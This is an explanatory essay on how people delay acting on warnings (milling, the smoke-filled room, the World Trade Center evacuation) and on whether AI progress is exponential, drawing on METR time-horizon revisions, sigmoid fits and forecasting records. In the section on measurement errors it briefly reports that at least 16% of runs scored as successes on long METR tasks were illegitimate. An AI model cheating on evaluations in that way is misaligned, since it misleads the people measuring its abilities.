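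People search harder for information when a danger seems more urgent. After Mount St. Helens first erupted ash and steam, many nearby residents checked the radio four or more times a day. When a danger has no clear date to act by, such as a 67% chance of a damaging earthquake within 30 years, people tend to wait passively for news, and an earthquake may strike before any comes.

Evidence for the model is mixed. *Risk Communication Emergency Response Preparedness* tested part of it with telephone surveys of 400 people in a petrochemical community in each of four years between 1995 and 2012. Residents' views of sheltering indoors, and of what others expected of them, predicted whether they intended to shelter during a chemical release, but their views of the threat did not. This supports Lindell and Perry's decision to include beliefs about actions and other people in the model, and suggests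 that convincing residents of a danger may not be enough to make them act.

Lindell and Perry expected some of these beliefs to work in a chain, with each affecting behaviour only through the next, but the few studies that tested this found only partial support. They also report that poor responses to disasters result more often from inadequate information than from faulty thinking, which is another reason not to attribute every delay to normalcy bias.

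### Milling

Researchers use the term "milling" for the period of checking and talking that follows a warning. The word originally described restless cattle moving around one another, and sociologists applied it to crowds. Ralph Turner and Lewis Killian made it part of their emergent norm theory, an account of how people behave when their usual rules don't cover the situation.

Earlier theories held that emotion spreads through a crowd like an infection, or that crowds attract people who already think alike. EBSCO's reference article on emergent norm theory presents the theory as an answer to weaknesses in both. Lumen Learning's *Collective Behavior* explains that Turner and Killian thought people in a crowd often begin with different ideas of what is appropriate. By talking and observing, they arrive at a new shared rule, such as "we should all leave by the back stairs". On this view, milling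 is how a group decides what is happening and what its members should do.

Mileti and Sorensen concluded that most people's first response to a warning, and perhaps their second and third, is to seek confirmation. They check more when they have more time, but also when they feel more at risk, so checking is not a reliable sign of disbelief. They check less when the warning is specific, when they have heard it several times and when they already know about the hazard.

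How many sources people check is less clear. In *How to Get Out Alive*, a 2005 article for *Time*, the journalist Amanda Ripley credits the sociologist Thomas Drabek with finding that most people consult four or more before leaving ahead of a disaster. Lindell and Perry give no typical number, but say that people facing imminent disaster may contact many others over minutes or hours. Any average would depend on how much time people had and whether checking the same news channel repeatedly counted once or several times.

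In January 2018, officials in Hawaii mistakenly sent phones an alert about an incoming ballistic missile and took 38 minutes to correct it. According to the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*, most residents who answered a survey looked for more information instead of taking shelter immediately. *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions* quotes one person who asked on Twitter, "Is this missile threat real?" Checking did no harm because the alert was false, but a real missile could have landed well within those 38 minutes.

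Most people also expect to check a warning. In the survey behind *Municipal Risk Communication and Public Trust* (2026), 72.5% said they would probably seek more information from the emergency services. Only 25.5% said they would probably do nothing until their local authority sent instructions, if that might take several hours. For a forest fire, that share fell to 14%.

*A Walk in the Park?* (2021) reports an experiment on how people react to app-based weather warnings in a virtual city. Receiving a warning did not make participants more inclined to look for further information, but feeling anxious did. This suggests that a warning may have to worry people before they start checking. However, the participants were in no danger from the weather, so the result may not apply to people who fear for their homes.

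Besides milling, people delay acting while they reunite their families and gather supplies, according to the National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018). These activities can overlap with milling. If one parent checks the news for 20 minutes while the other packs for 30, the household is ready in 30 minutes, and skipping the news check would save time only if the first parent helped to pack.

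### Messages that leave less to check

If people mill (search for and confirm information before acting) because a warning leaves questions unanswered, a more complete warning should shorten the delay. Wood, Mileti and colleagues (2018) tested this prediction of emergent norm theory in *Milling and Public Warnings* and found that longer messages made people less inclined to mill.

The same six researchers had described their experiments in the 2014 report that covered the Boulder flood. In a laboratory experiment with 155 people, Bean and colleagues compared alerts of 90, 140 and 1,380 characters. At the time, US phone alerts were limited to 90 characters and Twitter posts to 140. Participants rated how likely they would be, before acting, to look for more information about what had happened and about what to do. The longest messages produced the best results.

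In another experiment, with 468 people, the team started with a full-length message and left out one part at a time: the source, the hazard, the location, the time or the guidance on what to do. The guidance and the description of the hazard mattered most, and including them reduced milling.

A 90-character alert has little room to explain how to take shelter or why it would help. "Radiation hazard in this area until 5 PM. Take shelter now. County Fire Authority." uses 82 characters without explaining either. When Bean, Liu and colleagues (2016) discussed short alerts about a mock nuclear explosion with focus groups and interviewees, people often found them confusing, hard to believe and impersonal. These problems would make it harder for people to understand a warning, believe it and see that it applies to them.

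A later experiment casts some doubt on whether fuller messages reduce milling. In *Designing Effective Tsunami Messages*, Sutton, Vos and colleagues (2018) asked 401 people to imagine getting one of four tsunami warnings on their phones while on holiday on the California coast. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Warning | Understanding | Help in deciding what to do | Likelihood of acting before confirming |
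|---|---|---|---|
| Single message of 140 characters | 4.27 | 4.41 | 4.32 |
| Original official warning | 4.73 | 4.66 | 4.47 |
| Rewritten with more detail | 4.95 | 5.06 | 4.70 |
| Rewritten version sent as 11 short messages | 4.82 | 4.86 | 4.71 |

The detailed version clearly helped people understand and decide better than the short one did. The differences in the last column are in the expected direction but small enough to be due to chance. Moving to high ground is also a simpler instruction than sheltering from radiation, so people may have had fewer questions for the longer tsunami message to answer.

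All these experiments measured what people said they would do in an imaginary emergency. In the Boulder survey, which covered a real flood, people whose alerts included a web link were quicker to start checking the media and to avoid flooded areas. The link seems to have sped up checking rather than replaced it. But the links weren't assigned at random, so the people who received them may have differed from the others in other ways.

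A fuller message would also make people check less when the alert is false. If the Hawaii alert had given detailed, convincing instructions, more people would have taken shelter from a missile that didn't exist.

### The World Trade Center on 11 September 2001

People can be slow to leave even when the signs of danger are strong, as they were in the attack on the World Trade Center. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) interviewed 803 survivors by telephone. In the north tower, which the first plane hit, the median survivor started to leave after three minutes if they were below the 77th floor, and after five minutes if they were on floors 77 to 91, just below the impact. NIST found that people spent much of the delay seeking information, making sense of what had happened and preparing to go.

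Some survivors took much longer than the median. Ripley's article, which also draws on NIST's research, gives an average wait of six minutes and reports that at least 70% of survivors spoke with others before trying to leave. Both sets of figures leave out those who died, so we can't tell from them how long the victims waited or how many of them a faster start would have saved. Everyone above the 91st floor of the north tower was trapped, however quickly they reacted.

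The second plane hit the south tower about 16 minutes after the first plane hit the north tower, so a few minutes could decide whether someone in the south tower got below the impact zone. Shortly before the second impact, people there heard an announcement that their building was secure and they could return to their offices. Some who had started down turned back after checking with what seemed the best available source and getting wrong information.

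### The smoke-filled room

Bibb Latané and John Darley (1968) tested how other people affect the response to a possible fire. Writers on AI risk have since used the experiment as an analogy. Participants filled in a questionnaire in a small room, and after a few minutes the experimenters began releasing white smoke through a wall vent. The experimenters watched through a one-way mirror as the smoke filled the room, according to a textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico.

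Of the 24 participants who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke within six minutes, when the experimenters ended the test. Others sat in groups of three in which nobody knew about the smoke beforehand, and someone reported it in only three of the eight groups (38%). In the last condition, each participant sat with two actors told to ignore the smoke, and only one participant in ten reported it.

If each member of a group of three had been as likely to report the smoke as someone sitting alone, and had decided independently, at least one would have reported it in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). The observed rate was far lower. With only eight groups the true rate is uncertain, but chance alone can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

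People stay put partly because they treat others' calm as evidence that there is no danger. Participants who stayed often said afterwards that they had taken the smoke for steam or air-conditioning vapour. Each had looked at the others, seen no alarm and concluded that there was probably no fire. But the others may have looked calm only because they were doing the same thing.

Suppose a participant thinks there is a 30% chance of a fire, and expects any other person to stay seated 40% of the time if there is a fire and 90% if there isn't. By Bayes' rule, seeing one person stay seated should lower the estimate to 16%, and seeing two people who have judged independently should lower it to 8%. But if both are only waiting to see how everyone else reacts, their calm is not evidence, and it would be a mistake to treat them as if they had already made up their minds. The estimate should then stay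 at 30%.

Embarrassment may also have kept people in their seats, and some may have assumed that somebody else would report the smoke. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations. But the condition with actors shows that calm companions can greatly reduce reporting, even when the danger, if real, would threaten the participant too.

According to the podcast Skeptoid, a later study of video recordings from three places found that at least one bystander intervened in about 90% of public conflicts, and that intervention was most likely when the most people were present. This rate measures the chance that anyone helps, not the chance that a particular person does, so the apparent conflict with Latané and Darley may not be real. If fourteen bystanders each had only a 15% chance of stepping in, at least one would still do so about 90% of the time. A fight is also usually easier to recognize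 than a fire behind a vent, so bystanders have less need to look to others to work out what is happening.

Other people's behaviour can also prompt action. Lindell and Perry note that people become aware of evacuation as an option when they see neighbours packing their cars before a hurricane. Seeing neighbours pack is usually better evidence than seeing them calm, because packing takes effort and few people do it before they have made up their minds.

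### When checking is worth the time

Checking is most useful when false alarms are common and a quick, reliable answer is available. In the earlier example of a dam siren, only 1.8% of alarms are real, and leaving costs $200 but prevents a $100,000 loss in a real flood. If a phone call to the operators would settle whether the dam has broken, calling first would save about $196 per siren on average, because the resident would rarely leave because of a false alarm.

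The call may take too long. If *q* is the chance that calling first makes the resident too late to escape the loss in a real flood, the delay costs an average of about $1,770 × *q* per siren. Calling first is therefore better as long as *q* is below about 11%. *q* is probably below that if the dam is several hours upstream, but if the dam is just above the house, the resident should leave at once and call from higher ground.

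Milling also spreads the warning and helps people coordinate. According to a summary by Focus on Floods, a 1988 review by Sorensen and Mileti found that about half the public heard warnings informally from friends and family, and that this sped up the warning process. Emergency services usually needed three to four hours to warn a population, and some people heard nothing when there was less than an hour to warn them. A call to relatives may therefore be the first warning they receive. Callers may also arrange a lift or a place to stay, or agree on who will collect the children.

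However, too many calls at once can jam the telephone network, and people who can't get through may lose time trying. They may also misjudge how much time they have. Someone with ten hours before a hurricane and a four-hour drive to safety seems to have six hours to spare. If traffic and bad weather halve the average speed, the drive takes eight hours, leaving only two for confirming the warning and packing.

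## Whether AI progress is exponential, slowing or accelerating

A low forecast of AI progress shows exponential growth bias only if AI progress compounds. The debate over whether it does is mostly about METR's time horizon.

### METR's trend and its revisions

Kwa and colleagues got their seven-month doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date. The leading models in their data ran from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 with a horizon of about an hour. The first version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that horizons at 80% success were about one-fifth as long as those at 50%. It also raised the possibility that growth had sped up in 2024.

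In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The number of tasks rose from 170 to 228, and the number that would take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (old tasks for models before 2023) | 3.6-fold |
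| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR rounds 196 days up to seven months. Growth is faster when measured from a later starting point, as one would expect if progress had accelerated. But part of the change came from the new set of tasks, which lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. This made the line between them steeper although the models were the same. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

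Estimates from short periods are also unstable. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. Both are longer than METR's figures for the period since 2024, which include later models.

METR (2026) then corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons more than earlier ones. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's doubling time since 2023 as about 129 days as of October 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days, which excludes the original estimate of 196 days. The latest update, from November, gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months (about 110 days) and a horizon of about one working week.

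### The case for extending the line

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, argued for extrapolating the trend in a September 2025 essay, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He compares commentators on AI to those who treated a COVID-19 pandemic as a remote possibility in early 2020, when case counts were already growing exponentially. In Schrittwieser's view, people see an AI system make mistakes and conclude that it will never do the job, or they notice little difference between two successive chatbots and conclude that progress has stopped.

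The essay relies on METR's horizons and on GDPval, an OpenAI test that compares AI systems' work with that of experts in 44 occupations. Schrittwieser predicted that models would be able to work autonomously for an eight-hour day by mid-2026 and that at least one would match experts across many industries by the end of that year. The first prediction came true early, if METR's 50% horizon is a fair test. The second is harder to judge, because "many industries" is vague.

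A trend that has held for six years is decent evidence about the next year or two. The comparison with COVID-19 is weaker, because epidemiologists know why cases compound (each infected person infects others) and why that growth eventually stops, while nobody has an equally well-tested explanation for why time horizons double. Growing spending on chips may be part of the reason, and spending can't outgrow the economy forever. GDPval can't show long-run exponential growth, because the share of comparisons that a model wins can't exceed 100%.

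Some extrapolations also assume the exponential growth they are supposed to show. O'Neill and colleagues took the 10 models with "gpt" in their names from METR's list of 32, fitted a straight line to the logarithms of their 80% horizons, and extended it to the end of 2030. A straight line on a logarithmic scale represents exponential growth, so this method could not have revealed a slowdown.

### A sigmoid fitted to the same data

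Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's measurements support a plateau about as well as they support exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which the horizon gains fewer minutes each month, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. They also consider continued exponential growth plausible, and say they wanted to show how fragile the forecasts were.

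A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The fitted curve's inflection point falls between METR's measurements of 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 in July, so the fit implies a ceiling of roughly three and a half hours.

The fit looks good partly because Ge and colleagues minimized squared error in minutes, which counts a five-minute miss the same for a model with a five-minute horizon as for one with a three-hour horizon. On that measure, the sigmoid's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. A sigmoid with that ceiling and inflection point that also passes through the last reading in the data (173 minutes) puts GPT-4's horizon at about ten seconds in March 2023, whereas METR had measured 5.4 minutes. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which would penalize an error of that size heavily. Ge and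 colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, since each curve was built to minimize a different kind of error.

They also give a reason to expect a slowdown. In their second model, the horizon is the product of two technologies, each with its own S-curve:

horizon = *γ*₁ × base × (1 + *γ*₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is what a model can do without extended reasoning. "Reasoning" is the gain from training models to work through problems step by step, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in 2024. The constants *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ set how much each contributes.

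When the effects of several technologies multiply together, their growth rates roughly add. If two technologies each improve the horizon by 5% a month, it grows by about 10% a month. When the first levels off, growth falls to 5%, and when the second does, growth stops unless a third has arrived. A series of such technologies can therefore make progress look exponential for years. Ge and colleagues estimated that base abilities had passed their inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. Their model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

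METR answers the general question on its time-horizon page, without naming Ge and colleagues. It says a logistic curve fits poorly because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and that small differences in the early data can produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling. That sensitivity also limits what METR can conclude, because the same data can't rule out a distant ceiling.

Models released since then contradict the simple sigmoid. Claude Opus 4.5 was the first to exceed its ceiling of three and a half hours, at 320 minutes, but METR's confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes still included the ceiling. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, but even the bottom of the interval is well above the ceiling.

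The second model has probably failed too. At METR's original rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour time horizon would have grown to five or six hours by July 2026. Under the second model, base abilities would have been nearly flat by then and reasoning past its midpoint, so the horizon could have been at most roughly double that, or about 11 hours. METR's latest measurement is well above this limit, at about a working week.

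Ge and colleagues expected a plateau only if there was no further breakthrough, so they could reply that one has arrived. That would defend their model but make it much less useful as a forecast. If researchers can add another S-curve whenever growth continues, the model predicts a slowdown only when there is a separate reason to think that no new technology is coming.

### Three curves from the same start

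Suppose a system's horizon is one hour and is doubling every seven months. The table compares steady doubling with a logistic curve that would double at that rate if it had no ceiling, and a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

| Years from start | Logistic, ceiling of 20 hours | Steady doubling | Ever-faster doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 hours | 3.3 hours | 3.4 hours |
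| 2 | 7.2 hours | 11 hours | 16 hours |
| 3 | 13 hours | 35 hours | 116 hours |

The third curve fits infinitely many doublings into 7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70 months, so real growth has to stop following it before then.

After one year the highest curve is only 17% above the lowest, and METR's correction in March 2026 changed some horizons by more than that. After two years the highest is 2.2 times the lowest, but a measurement of one model still could not reliably separate the three curves. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 ran from about half the estimate to 2.3 times it, and the interval for Opus 4.6 reached 5.5 times the estimate. In the third year the gaps between neighbouring curves grow to roughly threefold, which a good measurement could detect.

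Independent errors partly cancel out when many models are measured. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the doubling time, since it only shifts the line up or down on a logarithmic scale. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. A systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every check.

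Errors that grow with task length are more of a problem, because they can look like a change in the growth rate. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest professionals, those tasks would seem shorter than they are, and recent growth would look too slow. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test for this. Cheating has the opposite effect. According to Metavert, a review found that at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. If the review missed some, recent horizons would be too high.

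The horizon has grown faster than any of the three curves over their first year. It was about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year later. Even at the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6, the horizon would have risen more than fivefold, compared with 3.4-fold on the fastest curve. Growth on METR's tasks has therefore very likely been faster than the original seven-month doubling.

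A single switch to a shorter but constant doubling time would also explain this, so it isn't evidence for the third curve. The arrival of reasoning models could have caused such a switch. If progress were still accelerating, the doubling time would keep shrinking. METR's January estimate for models since 2024 was 89 days, and its November estimate is about 110 days. The two estimates come from different tasks, so they don't show a slowdown, but they don't show further acceleration either.

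### How the measure sets the shape

The shape of the curve also depends on what one plots. In the next table, the horizon doubles every seven months, and the chance of success on eight-hour tasks is calculated from METR's formula with *β* set at 0.6. The index is an ability score that rises five points with each doubling of the horizon.

| Months | Time horizon | Ability index | Success on eight-hour tasks |
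|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 100 | 14% |
| 7 | 2 hours | 105 | 23% |
| 14 | 4 hours | 110 | 35% |
| 21 | 8 hours | 115 | 50% |
| 28 | 16 hours | 120 | 65% |
| 35 | 32 hours | 125 | 77% |
| 42 | 64 hours | 130 | 86% |

The success rate passes its inflection point at 21 months, although nothing has slowed down. It has to level off because it can't exceed 100%. Someone who sees only that column might report a plateau in the same month that someone else reports another doubling.

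Nguyen and Fithian found this relationship in METR's own data. They estimated an ability score for each AI system directly, and the rescaled scores were almost identical to METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale. A straight line on an index such as Epoch's is therefore compatible with horizons that keep doubling. Acceleration shows up on such an index as an upward bend. METR used Anthropic's in-house index to estimate the company's acceleration in this way, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

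A horizon can even double while the underlying improvements get smaller. Ge and colleagues cite 2025 work by Sinha and co-authors that shows how this can happen in tasks with many steps. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it has about a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task. With the same chance of success, it can finish 138 steps at 99.5% accuracy and 277 at 99.75%. The gains in accuracy shrink from half a percentage point to a quarter, but the length doubles each time. Whether this counts as fast progress depends on whether a user needs long tasks finished or single steps done right.

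Changing the definition of a horizon can change its length enormously. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines it as the task length at which an AI system's success rate crosses that of the people METR timed. By that definition, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 845,000 years, because its success rate had nearly caught up with theirs and the two curves hardly crossed. If better-motivated people would have done twice as well on the longest tasks, the figure drops to 36 minutes.

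METR's definition is much more stable, but its future trend will depend on which long tasks METR adds. Nguyen and Fithian note that the tasks they analysed go up to about 30 hours, and that the relationship between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is may not hold for longer tasks. If 100-hour tasks turned out to be only slightly harder for AI systems than 30-hour tasks, just as 30-minute tasks were only slightly harder than 2-minute ones, the horizon would jump with little gain in ability.

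### Benchmark tasks and real work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to how people use the graph. The graph measures software tasks, but people share it as evidence that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. METR warns against this reading. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the time horizons varied greatly, and AI systems did much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. Nguyen and Fithian cite two other studies, one on video understanding and one on a broad range of jobs, where the time a task takes people was a poor guide to what AI systems could do, so a time horizon means little for such tasks.

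AI progress may be uneven because some skills are easier to train than others. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. METR's tasks also need automatic scoring, so they may overrepresent the work on which AI is improving fastest.

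OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers real work inside the company. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that AI agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. That would put their 50% horizon at a few hours at most, compared with about a working week on METR's tasks. The agents handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a model after training).

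In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds a larger gap at 80% success. Naam converted models' scores on Epoch's index into METR horizons, which were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap may come from the conversion, or from real tasks that no system could have finished. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, a system would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its horizon would look very short.

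A shorter horizon on real work could still double just as quickly. Naam argues that it doesn't, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. This is the right kind of evidence, since it follows the same sort of work over time, but four months is short. Over four months, a horizon would grow by a factor of about 1.5 if it doubled every seven months, and about 2.2 if it doubled every 3.6 months. METR's intervals for single models are wider than that difference.

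## Whether people have underestimated AI progress

Nathan Meikle claims to have been the first to study exponential growth bias in judgments of technology. *Unaware or Unaccepting* (Meikle, 2018) reports six studies of Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Meikle expected people to underestimate AI partly because they misjudge compounding and partly because of motivated reasoning, the tendency to judge evidence in favour of the conclusion one wants.

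### What the public thought AI could do in 2017

In September 2017, Meikle asked 213 people when computers would be able to do each of 12 tasks, or when they had first done so. Meikle judged that AI had already done four of the tasks.

| Task | Year AI did it | Median answer | Answered "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat a human at matching images | 2015 | 2020 | 10% |
| Identify types of cancer in patients | 2016 | 2030 | 15% |
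| Beat a professional at poker | 2017 | 2020 | 7% |
| Scan legal documents for errors | 2017 | 2020 | 5% |

More than half of the participants put each of these achievements in the future. The cancer date is debatable because Meikle's main example is an IBM system that matched doctors' choice of treatment, which is a different task from identifying the disease. Going by the other three dates, the public was still several years behind.

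But the questions test whether people follow the news. Someone who had not heard that a program called Libratus beat four poker professionals that year would have given a later date, however well they understood compounding. Meikle infers that people were behind because they underestimate growth. That may be true of some of them, but the study can't distinguish them from people who simply hadn't heard the news. To do so, a researcher would have to tell everyone what AI can do now and how fast it has improved before asking for a forecast.

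### Compound interest and human-level AI

In another study, Meikle measured growth errors directly by asking 455 people to guess, without a calculator, what $1 would become at a fixed annual return. Each person saw one of six rates. The table gives the median error as a share of the correct answer for the three lowest rates, calculated from the dollar errors Meikle reports.

| Annual growth | Correct after 20 years | Median error | Correct after 40 years | Median error |
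|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.73 | 55% | $45 | 73% |
| 25% | $87 | 76% | $7,523 | 99% |
| 50% | $3,325 | 99% | $11.1 million | over 99.99% |

The errors grew with both the growth rate and the time horizon, as expected if people project growth in a straight line. Everyone who saw the 50% rate guessed too low for year 40. Their median guess was about $135, which is more than the $21 a straight line would give but equals growth of only 13% a year.

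If people made the same error about AI, they would expect human-level AI to arrive later than it will. Meikle tested this by asking 388 members of the public questions from two earlier surveys of AI experts. One question was when machines would be able to carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. The other was when a computer would pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a questioner reads typed answers and has to judge whether a person wrote them.

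| Milestone | Group | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most human professions | Public | 2040 | 2055 |
| Most human professions | Experts | 2045 | 2075 |
| Turing test | Public | 2030 | 2050 |
| Turing test | Experts | 2040 | 2075 |

The public expected both milestones sooner than the experts did, the opposite of what Meikle had predicted. The comparison is limited because the experts had answered in 2009 and around 2013, so the public had seen several more years of progress, and because Meikle had only the experts' medians and couldn't check whether the differences were due to chance. Forecasts that agree with experts can also be wrong. Still, the people who were years behind on AI's progress in poker came from the same pool as those who expected human-level AI early, so the group doesn't seem to underestimate AI in general.

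Self-driving cars are a similar case. Meikle asked Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, when such cars would drive 90% of the miles in the United States. Russell said 2025 or 2030, and thought most experts were more optimistic. The median answer from 100 members of the public was 2055. Meikle took the gap as a sign that the cars would arrive sooner than lay people expected, but at the end of 2026 people still drive nearly all of those miles.

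### Unwelcome conclusions

Meikle looked for motivated reasoning in the other three studies. In the first, 802 people chose from a list how much more intelligent humans were than computers (or the reverse) and how fast computers were improving each year. Meikle then showed them what their two answers implied. For someone who thought humans were 1,000 times more intelligent and computers improved by 50% a year, the implication was that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans in 50 years. Other participants answered the same questions about chimpanzees. On a seven-point scale, agreement with the implication averaged 4.29 when computers were compared with humans and 4.54 when they were compared with chimpanzees. The gap was wider, 4.31 against 4.89, among those who had chosen annual growth of at least 50%.

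Meikle attributes the gap to people not wanting computers to surpass them. It may also be easier to believe that computers will outdo a chimpanzee than a human. The list of growth rates jumped from 1% to 25%, so some people may have rejected the consequences of a rate they never really believed. People can also accept that computers are improving by 50% a year without believing that this will continue for half a century.

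The next study, with 639 people, avoids some of these problems. Participants rated how much they agreed with statements, such as that computers will be able to do most of today's human tasks by 2060. Some people also read that this would free humans to pursue their passions, and others that it would create mass unemployment. Agreement averaged 4.16 with no consequence attached, 4.15 with a good one and 3.66 with a bad one. Adding any consequence makes a statement less likely to be true, so some drop would be reasonable, but the good consequences caused almost none. People may have been rejecting bad news, or they may have had reasons to think that automation doesn't cause mass unemployment.

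In the last study, Meikle told 909 people that computers would either help with or replace humans in 50,000 American jobs by 2018, and that the number would then rise by 50,000 jobs, 10% or 50% a year. Participants again agreed more when computers would help (4.09) than when they would replace humans (3.48). They also agreed less when growth was fast (3.63) than when the same number of jobs was added each year (3.99). Meikle had predicted that an unwelcome outcome would make the growth error worse, but the two effects did not interact. Meikle notes that an interaction might have been found with a larger sample.

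The effect of the growth rate is hard to interpret because the date changed with it. People in the slow condition judged whether computers would take over or assist with essentially all jobs by the year 4516, while people in the fast condition judged whether this would happen by 2055. The 4516 claim is easier to believe, whatever one thinks about compounding. The 2055 date also allowed more time than the growth rate required, since 50,000 jobs growing at 50% a year would exceed the 125 million jobs in the question by 2038.

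Meikle and Bonner's *Unaware and Unaccepting* (2024) reports two experiments on the same themes. According to the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, several hundred Americans took part, and people rejected unwelcome implications even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves. The article illustrates the bias with a penny that doubles 64 times and is then worth "more than 184 billion dollars". The correct figure is about 184 quadrillion dollars, a million times as much.

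A newer project, *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* (2025), ran two survey experiments in Germany to test whether people's attitudes to AI and its regulation affect how they take in information about its performance. The experiments concern how well AI works today, so they don't show how people judge the speed of progress.

### Benchmark forecasts scored against results

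Forecasts with a deadline are more direct evidence than experiments. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict AI's best scores on four benchmarks. Three years later, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, began a similar survey that asked for predictions for the end of 2025. Epoch AI helped to analyse it. The table covers five questions from that survey and the two best-known benchmarks from Steinhardt's contest. Scores in brackets include OpenAI's o3, which appeared as the survey was starting.

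| Benchmark | Forecast for | Score at the start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | June 2022 | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | June 2022 | not given | 57.1% | about 68% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | End of 2025 | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | End of 2025 | 55% (72%) | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | End of 2025 | 35% | 62% | 82% |
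| OSWorld (using a computer) | End of 2025 | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | End of 2025 | 2% (24%) | 40% | 41% |

The first MATH forecast is one of the worst misses on record, partly because of timing. The forecast was 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) notes that this result, from a single model called Minerva, came out on the day the forecasts fell due. The previous best score was about 7%, so the forecast would have been too high if it had fallen due a day earlier.

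The forecasters still deserve some blame, because they had treated a result like Minerva's as almost impossible. Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty they could express, but a separate team, Samotsvety, worked without that limit and gave only about a one in four chance that the score would pass 50% by 2026. On the other two benchmarks, AI improved somewhat faster than expected at recognizing actions in videos and somewhat slower at recognizing images altered to fool it.

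Forecasters did better the next year, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt's own forecasts were slightly too high for MATH and too low for MMLU, and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters again predicted far too low a score on MMLU. In another tournament, superforecasters (generalists with excellent records) had at first been 95% sure that the best MATH score in 2024 would be below 55%. AI experts in the same tournament came closer.

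The 421 people who answered the AI Digest survey were mostly junior AI professionals, and half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their benchmark forecasts were good overall. They did worse on the effects of AI outside the laboratory, underestimating some and overestimating others. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

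### Three surveys of AI researchers

The group AI Impacts has asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016, their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2061. The date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, the first since ChatGPT's release.

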